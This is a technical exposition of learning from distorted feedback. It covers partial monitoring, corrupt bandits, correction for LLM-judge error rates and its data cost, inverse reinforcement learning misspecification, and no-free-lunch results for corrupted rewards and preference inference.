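| Symbol | x | y | x | y |

If the learner always sees x, A's average loss could be anything from 0.5 to 1. But x means A loses 0.5 more than B, and y means A loses 0.5 less, which is all the learner needs to choose between them.

In a globally observable game, as defined earlier, the difference in loss between any two actions i and j is a sum of functions of the symbols. Writing w(k, symbol) for the function that belongs to action k, this means that for every outcome o,

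L(i, o) − L(j, o) = Σₖ w(k, Φ(k, o)).

Here L is the loss table, Φ is now the feedback table, and the sum runs over all actions. The game is also *locally observable* if, for any two actions that compete directly for best, the learner can estimate the difference in their losses by playing only those two and any others that are equally good whenever the two tie for best.

A spam filter from the same paper shows why this distinction matters. The filter can mark a message as spam, deliver it, or ask for the correct label at a price c:

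| Action | Loss if spam | Loss if not spam | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark as spam | 0 | 1 | None |
| Deliver | 1 | 0 | None |
| Ask | c | c | The correct label |

Marking loses 1 less than delivering if the message is spam and 1 more if it isn't. We can express this difference by setting w to −1 when asking reveals spam, 1 when it reveals a legitimate message, and 0 otherwise. The game is therefore globally observable, and its difficulty depends on the loss from asking.

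Suppose asking about a message loses c = 0.2. If 80% of messages are spam, marking a message as spam also loses 0.2 on average. Near that point, the filter can ask questions to learn which action is better. If marking is better by a small gap d, the filter needs roughly 1/d² questions to find out. Each question loses d more than marking would, so the total extra loss is about 1/d. Choosing the wrong action over T rounds adds a loss of at most dT. The worst gap is about 1/√T, where these two losses are equal and the regret is about √T.

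Now suppose c = 0.8. Asking is never the best action, because guessing the likelier label loses at most 0.5. Even when half the messages are spam, asking loses 0.3 more than guessing. After n questions, the filter's estimate of the share of spam is accurate to within about 1/√n, so the filter may still lose about that much on each of T rounds. Leaving out constants, the total loss is n + T/√n. The filter does best by asking about T^(2/3) questions, which makes both terms about T^(2/3).

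| Class | Condition | Worst-case regret over T rounds | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is best for every outcome | 0 | Asking is free |
| Easy | Locally observable, but not trivial | About √T | c is above 0 and at most 0.5 |
| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | About T^(2/3) | c is above 0.5 |
| Hopeless | Not globally observable | Proportional to T | Asking is impossible |

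Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, regret is about 1,000 in the easy game and 10,000 in the hard one. In the hopeless game, it is at least 500,000 in the worst case, because the filter can't do better than tossing a coin.

*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) named the four classes for games with two outcomes, and *Cleaning up the neighborhood* completed the classification for all finite games. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) extended it to games with finitely many actions whose losses and observations depend linearly on an unknown quantity.

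A checker with known error rates doesn't fit directly into this classification. An outcome would have to specify both whether the answer is good and whether the checker makes a mistake. Partial monitoring allows any mixture of outcomes, whereas known error rates restrict how often mistakes occur. Gajane and colleagues study corrupt bandits separately partly because of this need for extra constraints. For a fixed set of options, their algorithms' regret grows only logarithmically in T.

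*Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* applies the theory to a service that has a cheap, weak language model and an expensive, strong one. Serving the weak model's answer incurs no loss if the answer is right and a loss greater than 1 if it is wrong, but doesn't reveal which. Querying the strong model incurs a loss of 1 and reveals whether the weak model's answer was right, assuming the strong model is always right. This game is easy because the informative action is one of the two that could be optimal. The service can therefore learn from the queries it sends to the strong model when the weak model's answer seems too likely to be wrong.

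## How much data does correction need, and how accurate must the known distortion be?

A checker's verdicts identify the share of good answers whenever its signal strength J isn't zero. The corrected reward, (signal − a)/J, is right on average, but dividing by a small J magnifies the noise in each verdict, so the learner may need more verdicts than anyone could collect.

If a share p of a policy's answers pass, the verdicts have a variance of p(1 − p). Dividing a quantity by J divides its variance by J², so

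variance of the corrected reward = p(1 − p) / J².

Suppose half of the answers are good and the checker makes both kinds of error equally often. Half of the answers then pass, so the verdicts have the same variance as the true rewards, 0.25. Averaging n corrected rewards divides their variance by n, so the learner needs 1/J² times as many verdicts as it would need true rewards. The last column shows how many verdicts it needs to estimate the share of good answers with a standard error of 0.01.

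| J | Data needed, relative to true rewards | Verdicts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,500 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 6,900 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 62,500 |
| 0.02 | 2,500 | 6.25 million |

If each verdict took a person one minute, 2,500 verdicts would take about 42 hours, and 6.25 million would take about 50 years of full-time work.

The factor 1/J² is only a rough guide because the amount of data needed also depends on p(1 − p). If 95% of the answers are good and a = b = 0.2, the true rewards hardly vary but the verdicts still do, so the learner needs about 10 times as much data rather than the 2.8 times given by 1/J².

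The learner needs much less data if the checker errs in only one direction. If the checker never passes a bad answer (a = 0), and θ is the share of good answers, then p = Jθ and the variance is θ(1 − Jθ)/J, which grows like 1/J instead of 1/J². With J = 0.02 and half of the answers good, the learner needs about 100 times as much data rather than 2,500 times. The difference is also large when the checker grades a single answer repeatedly with independent errors. With a = 0 and b = 0.98, one pass proves that the answer is good, and 149 verdicts are enough to catch 95% of good answers. With a = b = 0.49, which also gives J = 0.02, the learner needs about 6,800 verdicts to be right 95% of the time.

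### Can a better method avoid the cost?

Gajane and colleagues prove that, for bandit problems, no algorithm can avoid it in the long run. Take an inferior option whose average true reward is Δ below that of the best option. Over T rounds, any algorithm that does reasonably well on every such problem must lose at least about

Δ log T / d(λ, g(μ₁))

on that option. This is the full form of the lower bound described earlier, with λ for the option's average feedback and g(μ₁) for what that feedback would be if the option were as good as the best one. The function d is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how easily data can tell two pass rates apart. With fixed error rates, the two averages differ by JΔ. If they are also close to one half, d is about 2J²Δ², so the loss is about log T/(2J²Δ).

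For example, suppose one option succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, the two error rates are equal, and the learner has a million rounds. According to the bound, it must try the worse option about 680 times if it sees true rewards, 1,900 times if J = 0.6 and 17,300 times if J = 0.2. At J = 0.02 the formula gives 1.7 million, which is more than the number of rounds. The formula is only accurate for large T, but a million rounds is still too few to tell the options apart reliably, because even if the learner tried each one half a million times, the difference in feedback would be only about two standard errors.

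The main algorithm achieves the same leading term, so the bound can't be raised. A second algorithm uses Thompson sampling, which picks each option with its estimated probability of being the best, and can get as close to the bound as desired.

When users distort their own feedback to protect their privacy, the learner needs more data. Under local differential privacy, seeing a user's report can change the odds between two possible true answers by a factor of at most e^ε, for a chosen number ε. With yes-or-no answers, the highest possible J under this limit is (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). Warner's spinner with p = 0.75 has e^ε = 3 and J = 0.5, so the learner needs about four times as much data. If users allow the odds to change by only about 10%, J falls to 0.05 and the learner needs about 400 times as much.

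For distortions with more than two levels, van Rooyen and Williamson define a *contraction coefficient* α, the largest value of V (the measure of difference used in Le Cam's method) between any two rows of the confusion matrix. For a pass-or-fail verdict α equals |J|, and for the earlier three-level grader that is right 80% of the time it equals 0.7. If Le Cam's method gives a lower bound of C/√n on the regret from n clean examples, then the lower bound for n distorted examples is C/√(αn). The learner therefore needs at least 1/α times as much data to reach the same bound.

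Their upper bound from the corrected loss is about 1/J² times as much data in the pass-or-fail case. At J = 0.02, the lower bound is 50 times as much data and the upper bound is 2,500 times. Van Rooyen and Williamson did not know in general which bound was too loose. The examples above suggest that neither can be improved much if it depends on J alone, since at this J one-sided errors need about 100 times as much data and two-sided errors need 2,500 times.

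Wang and colleagues prove that if Q-learning can sample any state and action, it needs at most on the order of 1/det(C)² times as many samples as with true rewards. Here det(C) is the determinant of the confusion matrix. They also show that with M levels and rewards from 0 to R_max, the variance of the corrected reward is at most M²R_max²/det(C)². For a pass-or-fail verdict the determinant is J, so this bound is 4/J². The actual variance, p(1 − p)/J², is at most a sixteenth of that.

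With many levels, a bound based on the determinant can greatly overstate how much data the learner needs. For example, if a grader reports the true level 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of 17 levels at random, the determinant is 0.7¹⁶, or about 0.0033, so the bound allows for 90,000 times as much data. But the correction stretches the reward signal by a factor of only 1/0.7. If a policy's rewards are spread evenly over the levels, the learner needs about twice as much data.

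### Accepting some bias to reduce noise

Wang and colleagues suggest that a learner can reduce the noise by recording a weighted average of the observed reward and the corrected one. For a checker with a = b = 0.4, and therefore J = 0.2, full correction records 3 for a pass and −2 for a fail, while an equal mixture records 2 and −1. The mixture averages 0.2 on bad answers and 0.8 on good ones, so it is biased, but its variance is 64% lower.

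The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error when the learner estimates the value of a bad answer, assuming that the checker's errors are independent.

| Number of verdicts | Full correction | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

The mixture is better up to about 100 verdicts. After that its bias matters more than the noise it removes.

Mixing doesn't help the learner choose between options that have the same error rates. The difference between good and bad answers shrinks from 1 to 0.6, and the difference between the two recorded numbers shrinks from 5 to 3. The signal and the noise therefore fall by the same factor. In a learning algorithm, this is like using a smaller step size and adding a constant to every reward.

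### When the assumed error rates are slightly wrong

More verdicts reduce noise, but they don't correct a mistake in the assumed error rates. Suppose the learner assumes a = b = 0.4, but the false-positive rate is really 0.5. Worthless answers then pass half the time, and their corrected reward averages (0.5 − 0.4)/0.2 = 0.5 instead of 0. In general, underestimating the false-positive rate by d raises the recovered value of a worthless answer by d divided by the assumed J. The same 0.1 error would add only 0.11 if the assumed J were 0.9.

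Good answers still average 1, because their pass rate depends only on b. Overlooking part of the false-negative rate has the opposite effect. It lowers the recovered value of good answers and leaves bad ones at 0. If a share θ of the answers are good, the error in the estimate of θ is

[(1 − θ) × overlooked false positives − θ × overlooked false negatives] / assumed J.

At J = 0.02, an error of 0.0002 in the false-positive rate shifts the estimated value of a worthless answer by 0.01.

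How the mistake changes the learner's choices depends on which options it affects. Suppose 50% of option A's answers and 60% of option B's are good, and the learner again assumes that a = b = 0.4.

| | Recovered value of A | Recovered value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed rates are correct | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| False-positive rate is really 0.45 for both | 0.625 | 0.7 |
| False-positive rate is really 0.45 for A only | 0.625 | 0.6 |

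The shared mistake shrinks the gap but leaves B ahead, while the mistake confined to A reverses the ranking. A shared mistake can also reverse the ranking if it is large enough to change the sign of J. If the false-positive rate were really 0.65 for both options, J would be −0.05, and worthless answers would average 1.25 while good ones averaged 1. Shared mistakes are also dangerous when the learner can prolong an episode to collect more false positives.

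*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* found a reversal in real data when it compared two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the biology questions of the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma answered 76.6% of the questions correctly and Qwen 71.8%. A third model, Mistral Large, judged whether their reasoning led to the right answer. It passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma.

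The raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 percentage points behind Qwen. Correcting both models with the error rates measured on Qwen widened the gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. Qwen's error rates were wrong for Gemma, and the correction magnified that mistake. Correcting each model with its own rates removed the false confidence, but the interval for the difference ran from −64 to +53 points.

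Small differences in error rates can also reverse the apparent ranking of two nearly equal models. In mathematics, Gemma was 0.3 points ahead, and the models' J values did not differ significantly. Correcting with Qwen's error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

### When the model of human behaviour is wrong

A learner that infers rewards from behaviour has to assume a model of how people act on their rewards, and no such model is exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in the model are harmless given unlimited data.

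If the learner assumes that a person is Boltzmann-rational, it will find the optimal policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Suppose three actions are worth 10, 9 and 0, and a person takes the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. The learner correctly identifies the best action but concludes that the other two are equally good. To rank all policies correctly, the learner needs the person to be Boltzmann-rational, but it can assume the wrong β. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour is not robust to similar errors in its assumption.

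None of the usual models tolerates any error in the person's discount factor or the environment's transition probabilities if the learner must recover exactly the right optimal policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee similar policies. Skalse and Abate had earlier presumed that the policies would be similar, but left the question for later work.

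The 0-to-1 scale mentioned earlier for the difference between two reward functions is a distance called STARC. It first removes harmless differences due to potential shaping and redistribution over successor states, by replacing each reward function with the smallest one that differs from it only in those ways. It then scales both to length 1 and takes half the straight-line distance between them. The result is 1 if the two functions point in opposite directions and 0.5 if the angle between them is 60 degrees.

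A model f is *ε-robust* to data from another model g if the learned reward function is always within a distance ε of the true one. Formally, f(R1) = g(R2) must imply that R1 and R2 are at most ε apart, and a few technical conditions must also hold. Skalse and Abate prove three negative results:

- If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the usual models are not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, provided that actions have some effect on the next state.
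- The same holds if the assumed transition probabilities are wrong by any amount.
- If the person's policy may differ slightly from the model's prediction in an arbitrary way, no continuous model is ε-robust for any ε below 1. This covers the Boltzmann model.

In the kitchen example, a tiny error in the discount factor matters if the potential is large enough. With a potential of 1,000, the extra rewards for entering and leaving are 900 and −1,000. After discounting, they cancel at an assumed γ of 0.90, but if the true γ is 0.91, every visit appears to reduce the total reward by 10, which could outweigh everything the person cares about.

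The third result has a different cause. Suppose a person values A at 0.001 more than B. With β = 1, they choose A 50.025% of the time. If they valued B at 0.001 more instead, they would choose A 49.975% of the time, so a model that is wrong by 0.05 percentage points could confuse the two cases. The STARC distance between the two reward functions is 1, the maximum, because they rank the options in opposite orders. But the learner would lose only 0.001 by choosing the wrong option. STARC is designed to ignore the scale of the rewards, so a large distance doesn't always mean a large regret.

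Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion using different measures of error. They measure error in the reward function by the squared distance between the learned and true reward parameters, and error in the behavioural model by the KL divergence between the person's actual choices and the model's predictions.

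They also begin by proving that, for any finite set of demonstrations with continuous actions, there is a person whose choices are arbitrarily close to the model in every state and for every reward function, but whose true parameters are very far from the learned ones. The proof constructs this person by changing the model's probabilities for exactly the actions in the dataset, and a real person is unlikely to differ from the model in that way.

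Their positive result assumes that the data determine a unique reward function and that the person's policy and the model are both *strongly log-concave* in the parameters. Roughly, this means that once an action becomes less likely as a parameter rises, it can't become more likely again as the parameter rises further. If c measures the strength of this property, then

expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

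where the average is over the states that the person visits, under the true reward function.

For example, suppose a learner infers the gap in value between two options and knows it lies between −2 and 2. For the logistic model with β = 1, c is about 0.105. If the true gap is 1, the model predicts the person will choose the better option 73.1% of the time. If the person actually does so 76% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.0022, and the bound limits the error in the gap to 0.20, assuming the person's own policy is at least as log-concave. The actual error is 0.15. The bound applies to the squared error, so halving the limit on the error requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

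In experiments with simulated biases and real human demonstrations, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward, but they acknowledge that some simple navigation problems violate log-concavity. Skalse and Abate object that data rarely determine a unique reward function, and that two reward functions can have similar parameters but rank policies in opposite ways.

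The two sets of results are compatible. Hong and colleagues assume a unique reward function, which excludes the large cancelling rewards in the kitchen example. In the example with a gap of 0.001, their measure of the distance between the two cases is tiny, while STARC's is as large as possible. A designer who knows that the important gaps are large has some reason to trust Hong and colleagues' bound. But if the learned reward will guide choices between nearly equal options, or choices under a different discount factor, a small error in the model could change the decision. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of possible rewards to exclude the problematic pairs, as long as the set still contains the true reward.

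### Measuring the distortion with trusted labels

In practice, someone has to estimate the error rates a and b, usually by having people label a sample of answers, treating those labels as the truth, and comparing the checker's verdicts with them.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* calculates how uncertainty about these rates carries over into the corrected estimate. If the sample contains m₀ bad answers and m₁ good ones, and the checker also grades n other answers, the variance of the estimated share of good answers is about

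[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² a(1 − a)/m₀ + θ² b(1 − b)/m₁ ] / J².

Only the first term shrinks as the checker grades more answers. The other two depend on the number of trusted labels. A small J makes all three terms larger.

Suppose half of the answers are good and the checker has the earlier error rates, a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. With trusted labels on 100 good and 100 bad answers and unlimited verdicts, the corrected estimate has a 95% interval of about ±8.9 percentage points. Labelling 200 random answers and ignoring the checker would give ±6.9 points, so the correction is less precise than using the same number of trusted labels alone.

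When the two error rates are equal and half of the answers are good, the correction is more precise than the labels alone only if J is above about 0.71. At J = 0.8, it is more precise if between 17% and 83% of the answers are good. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested seven language models as judges of conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two responses is better. None was accurate enough to make the correction more precise than human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

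PPI++ combines the two sources. It takes the share of good answers among the trusted labels and adds λ times the difference between the checker's pass rate on the other answers and its pass rate on the labelled sample. The best λ is about θ(1 − θ)J/(p(1 − p)). In the example this is 0.625, and the interval narrows to ±5.5 points. As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the estimate approaches the one from the trusted labels alone instead of magnifying noise.

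PPI++ requires the labelled sample to resemble the answers that the learner wants to assess. Suppose half of the sample answers are good, but 80% of the new answers are. The pass rate rises from 60% to 78%, and PPI++ estimates the share of good answers at 0.5 + 0.625 × 0.18 = 61%. The ordinary correction gives the right share, (0.78 − 0.3)/0.6 = 80%, because it requires only the error rates to stay the same. PPI++ would also give 80% with λ = 1/J, but it would then be identical to the ordinary correction and would magnify noise just as much.

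The ordinary correction is therefore safer when the mixture of good and bad answers is likely to change but the error rates are not. If the error rates differ between models, as they did in biology, each model needs its own trusted labels.

An evaluator who can choose which answers to label should label more of the kind that contributes more uncertainty. If only 10% of the answers are good, the best split for the checker above is about 14 bad answers for every good one. With 200 labels in total, this split makes the interval about a quarter narrower than an equal split. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests labelling about ten answers of each kind first to get rough error rates, then using those rates to plan the rest.

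Uncertainty about the error rates matters less when comparing two models if the rates are the same for both. The estimated difference in accuracy is then the difference in pass rates divided by J, and a drops out. A mistake in J changes the size of this difference but not its sign, unless the estimate of J has the wrong sign. In the biology data, the 95% interval for Gemma's J ran from −0.06 to 0.25, so even its sign was uncertain.

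*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends that evaluators report both error rates and J with intervals, say whether the compared models shared one set of trusted labels, and report the difference in J between the models. If the interval for this difference includes zero, that isn't enough to justify sharing labels, as the mathematics example showed. When J is moderate or high for both models, the paper recommends PPI++ with separate labels for each. When J is low, it recommends making weaker claims instead of looking for the method with the most favourable result.

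Its results on law questions show how much the choice of method can matter when J is low. Gemma answered 33% of them correctly, but Mistral Large, whose J on Gemma's answers was about 0.14, marked 72% correct. Correcting with Qwen's error rates gave an estimate of 35%, with an interval from 0 to 65%, while correcting with Gemma's own rates gave 2%. PPI++ gave 37%, with an interval from 29% to 45%, mostly because it relied on the trusted labels. It did less well in biology, where it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 15 points instead of 5.

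## What can be learned when the distortion is only partly known?

Trusted labels can narrow down a checker's error rates, but they don't exist for many kinds of feedback. In those cases, the distortion is known only to belong to some class, and what can be learned depends on which distortions that class contains.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Everitt and colleagues begin with the largest possible class of possible worlds. The true reward function may assign each state any of several equally spaced values from 0 to 1, and the sensor in each state may turn each true value into any reading. A policy's *worst-case regret* is its largest regret in any of these worlds. They prove that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have in any of these worlds.

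The proof pairs each world with a second one:

1. Every reward function Ṙ has a mirror image, 1 − Ṙ, in which the best states become the worst. The mirror image is possible because every reward function is.
2. Every distortion C has a partner C⁻, which flips the true reward and then applies C, so that C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x). The partner is possible because every distortion is.
3. The mirror image and the partner together produce the original readings, since C⁻_s(1 − Ṙ(s)) = C_s(Ṙ(s)). The learner therefore behaves in the same way in both worlds.
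4. At every step, the learner's true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1. Over t steps, its two totals add up to t.

Let G be the learner's expected total in the original world, and let M and m be the highest and lowest expected totals any policy could get there. In the mirror world the learner gets t − G, and the best policy gets t − m. The learner's regrets in the two worlds are therefore M − G and G − m. They add up to M − m, which is the regret of the worst policy in the original world, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m. Choosing the world where M − m is largest gives the theorem.

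Suppose a robot can stand in the kitchen or the shower, and each location is worth either 0 or 1. The robot's sensor reads 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower.

| | Honest sensors | Inverted sensors |
|---|---|---|
| True reward of the kitchen | 0 | 1 |
| True reward of the shower | 1 | 0 |
| Reading in the kitchen | 0 | 0 |
| Reading in the shower | 1 | 1 |

If the robot spends a share p of its time in the shower, its loss per step is 1 − p when the sensors are accurate and p when they are inverted. Choosing by coin toss gives a loss of 0.5 in both cases, and no policy has a lower worst-case loss.

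With more states, the worst-case regret is higher than the theorem implies. A robot that can stand in any of n rooms spends at most 1/n of its time in at least one of them. Because the readings fit every reward function, that room could be worth 1 and the others 0. The robot's worst-case regret is therefore at least 1 − 1/n per step.

### Where knowledge of the distortion breaks the proof

A learner that knows C has excluded every other distortion, so the proof fails at its second step unless C is its own partner, which requires C_s(1 − x) = C_s(x) for every state s and reward x. An honest sensor doesn't meet this condition because it gives different readings for 0 and 1. If the robot knows both its sensors are honest, it can conclude that the shower is worth 1.

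A sensor stuck at 1 does meet the condition, because it gives the same reading for x and 1 − x. This is why knowing the distortion did not reveal the shower's value in the earlier example. Film C's disagreement rate, 2μ(1 − μ), is also the same for μ and 1 − μ, so the film's popularity could be either 30% or 70%.

Knowing which sensor is stuck still limits the robot's loss. In the earlier example, where the kitchen was worth 0.5, a wrong choice lost at most 0.5 per step. Choosing by coin toss therefore has a worst-case expected loss of 0.25 per step, half the loss when the robot knew nothing about either sensor.

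### A bias of unknown direction

Everitt and colleagues call the theorem unsurprising, since a class containing every distortion leaves no connection between readings and rewards. They take it as a reason to specify that connection. But the proof works for any class that contains the partner of each of its distortions, and the robot example used just two distortions. With two rooms, a designer who knows that either all sensors are accurate or all are inverted faces the same worst-case loss as one who has ruled out no distortions. With more rooms, this knowledge helps, because tossing a coin to choose between the rooms with the highest and lowest readings keeps the loss to at most 0.5 per step. But the learner still can't tell which of those two rooms is better.

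The same problem arises with a bias of known size but unknown direction. Suppose a checker makes both kinds of error at the same rate and its signal strength J is either 0.6 or −0.6. If J is 0.6, good answers pass 80% of the time and bad ones 20%. If J is −0.6, these rates are swapped. If repeated checks have independent errors, the learner can use them to sort answers into two groups, but it can't tell which group is good. If 56% of a batch passes, the share of good answers is 60% if J is 0.6 and 40% if J is −0.6, and the learner can't tell which.

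If the learner knows that even one answer is good, seven verdicts on it reveal the direction of the distortion with 97% reliability. The learner can then determine the quality of the other answers too, as long as the direction is the same for all of them.

Unequal error rates can reveal the direction without any trusted answer. Suppose the checker has a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, but faulty software may be reversing every verdict. Good answers then pass 90% of the time, or 10% if verdicts are reversed, and bad answers pass 30% of the time, or 70% if reversed. All four rates differ, so repeated verdicts on one answer identify both its quality and the direction. The no-free-lunch proof doesn't apply because the class doesn't include the checker it requires, one that passes 30% of good answers and 90% of bad ones.

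### A sample bound that doesn't hold

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, studies comparisons whose bias can run in either direction. A share α of questions are hard. On easy questions, the label saying which answer is better is a coin toss. On hard ones, the label favours the truly better answer with probability ½ + ε in one possible world and ½ − ε in the other. The better answer to each hard question also differs between the two worlds. A learner that follows the best policy for the wrong world loses an average reward of γ.

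Gaikwad states two main results:

- After n comparisons, the worst-case loss is at least (γ/4) exp(−nακ), where κ = 4ε atanh(2ε) is the KL divergence between labels with probabilities ½ + ε and ½ − ε.
- If an oracle flags the hard questions, the learner can reduce its loss to any level η with about ln(γ/η)/(2αε²) queries.

However, when there are two answers to choose from, as in Gaikwad's own synthetic example, the labels turn out to be identical in both worlds. With ε = 0.1, a hard question looks like this:

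| | World + | World − |
|---|---|---|
| Truly better answer | A | B |
| How often the label favours the better answer | 60% | 40% |
| How often the label favours A | 60% | 60% |

The reversed bias offsets the effect of the reversed reward on the data, as in the no-free-lunch proof. The KL divergence between the two worlds' data is therefore 0 instead of κ for each hard question, and no number of comparisons can distinguish the two worlds. Whichever answer the learner chooses is wrong in one of them. In the synthetic example, where reversing the rewards leaves the size of each gap unchanged, the losses in the two worlds add up to γ, so the worst-case loss is always at least γ/2.

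The lower bound is still true but far too weak, because it shrinks towards zero as n grows while the actual worst-case loss never falls below γ/2. The result about the oracle is false for any target η below γ/2. Its proof relies on a majority vote over labels whose average depends on the world. The learner cannot construct such a vote, because the oracle identifies where the bias is but not its direction. The learner would have to count how often the label favours the better answer, which requires knowing which answer is better. It can count how often the label favours A, but that is 60% in both worlds.

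Both results would hold if the learner knew the direction and only the better answer differed between worlds. The label would then favour A 60% of the time in one world and 40% in the other. But the results still would not support Gaikwad's claim in the online abstract that learning requires exponentially many samples. The bound on the loss falls exponentially as n grows, so the number of samples needed rises only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, about 4,000 comparisons bring the bound down to γ/100.

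The learner needs information from outside the comparisons to find the direction in the original setup. With ε = 0.1, trusted answers to about 65 hard questions, each with one comparison, would reveal the direction with 95% reliability.

### Preferences and planning flaws

A learner that infers a person's reward function from behaviour faces a similar problem, because the distortion is the person's way of turning preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this the person's *planner*, p, so a person with reward function R follows the policy p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows this policy perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that haven't arisen, but knows nothing about p.

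"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that any reward function can explain any behaviour if nothing is known about the person's planner, the map from reward function to policy. For any reward function R, some planner ignores R and always produces the observed policy. By the same argument as for corrupt sensors, a learner trying to serve the person can't guarantee regret below half the maximum. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because a planner that ignores R can also produce whatever they do there.

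Choosing the simplest explanation seems like an obvious way out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. To see why this may not help, consider an example from Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. A student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The behaviour has at least five explanations:

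| Explanation | How the student plans | What the student wants |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Underestimates how long work takes | To submit on time |
| Indifferent | Follows fixed rules, whatever the reward | Nothing |
| Greedy | Picks the highest immediate reward | To do exactly what they do at each moment |
| Anti-greedy | Picks the lowest immediate reward | To avoid exactly what they do at each moment |
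| Negated | Reverses the sign of every reward, then plans as in the ordinary explanation | To miss the deadline |

A program for the indifferent, greedy or anti-greedy explanation is only a few lines longer than a program for the student's policy. No explanation can be much shorter than the policy's program, because running the explanation's planner on its reward function produces the policy. These three are therefore close to the shortest possible. The negated explanation is about as long as the ordinary one, because reversing two signs takes little code. The proofs assume a programming language in which these operations are short, since a contrived language could represent any chosen explanation with a single symbol.

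Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the ordinary explanation is considerably longer than the shortest ones. It has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and that nobody has found a simple method for separating preferences from biases.

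This conjecture is the weakest part of their case. Human behaviour is complicated, and the shortest program that produces it might contain the ordinary preferences and biases. Nobody has found that program yet, but this doesn't show that a shorter one exists, just as the lack of a complete theory of physics doesn't show that simplicity is a bad guide to physical laws.

The result about reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture, but it leaves open how well simplicity could separate the two explanations. Under a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit of program length, a difference of ten bits would favour the shorter explanation by about 1,000 to 1, but the proof doesn't determine which explanation is shorter. An assistant that chose the wrong one would predict the student's behaviour perfectly and still help the student miss the deadline.

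Taking running time into account doesn't rule out the indifferent explanation either, because its planner only runs the policy and so is about as fast as the policy.

Looking inside the person's decision process might help identify their objective. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a poker hand that loses only if Bob holds two tens, and she calls. She may want the money, in which case her algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. Or she may want Bob to win, in which case it estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour, such as how confident he seems, and calls if it is below 50%. Someone who could read the algorithm could tell which she wanted, but only if they knew what its variables represented.

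### Assumptions about the person

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that observation alone can't supply. Shah and colleagues tested some of these with simulated people navigating small grids. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, because someone who reverses every sign could do so consistently too. They therefore also assumed either that the person's planning is close to optimal or that the learner already knows the person's reward function in some tasks.

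Learning the planner from data could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But the learned planner was a neural network that only approximated planning, and its inaccuracies outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) makes a weaker assumption: the person may choose badly at first, as long as their average regret per round approaches zero with practice. In a repeated choice with a fixed set of options, the learner can predict that the person's last action is the best one. With rewards between 0 and 1, if the person's total regret over 1,000 rounds is at most 60, the learner's is at most 61.

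A person who eventually settles on the best option doesn't reveal how much worse the other options are, just as an optimal demonstrator doesn't. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for any prediction method, there is such a person for whom the error in the estimated rewards doesn't shrink on average. If the person's choices instead converge to the Boltzmann model with a known β, the learner can recover the rewards once it knows their sum, which fixes the constant that choices can't reveal. Both assumptions rule out the negated explanation, because a person whose preferences had the opposite sign would settle on the worst option instead of the best.

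### When only a few states are corrupt

When some sensors may be corrupt, a natural assumption is that most of them work. Everitt and colleagues suppose that at most q of the risky states have corrupt readings and that the remaining states are known to be safe. They also assume an easy environment, in which the learner can reach every state and stay there, and high rewards are common. For any threshold δ, at most a share δ of the risky states have true rewards below δ, so at least half of them have true rewards of at least 0.5.

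In their Theorem 16, they consider a Bayesian learner that starts with a prior over possible worlds and maximises its expected true reward. It treats readings only as evidence, so it has no wish to inflate them. They prove that, even if only two states can be corrupt, this learner's worst-case regret per step can be as high as

1 − 1/(number of risky states).

(The shorter conference paper by Everitt and colleagues has the total number of states in this formula, but the construction in the full proof gives the number of risky ones.)

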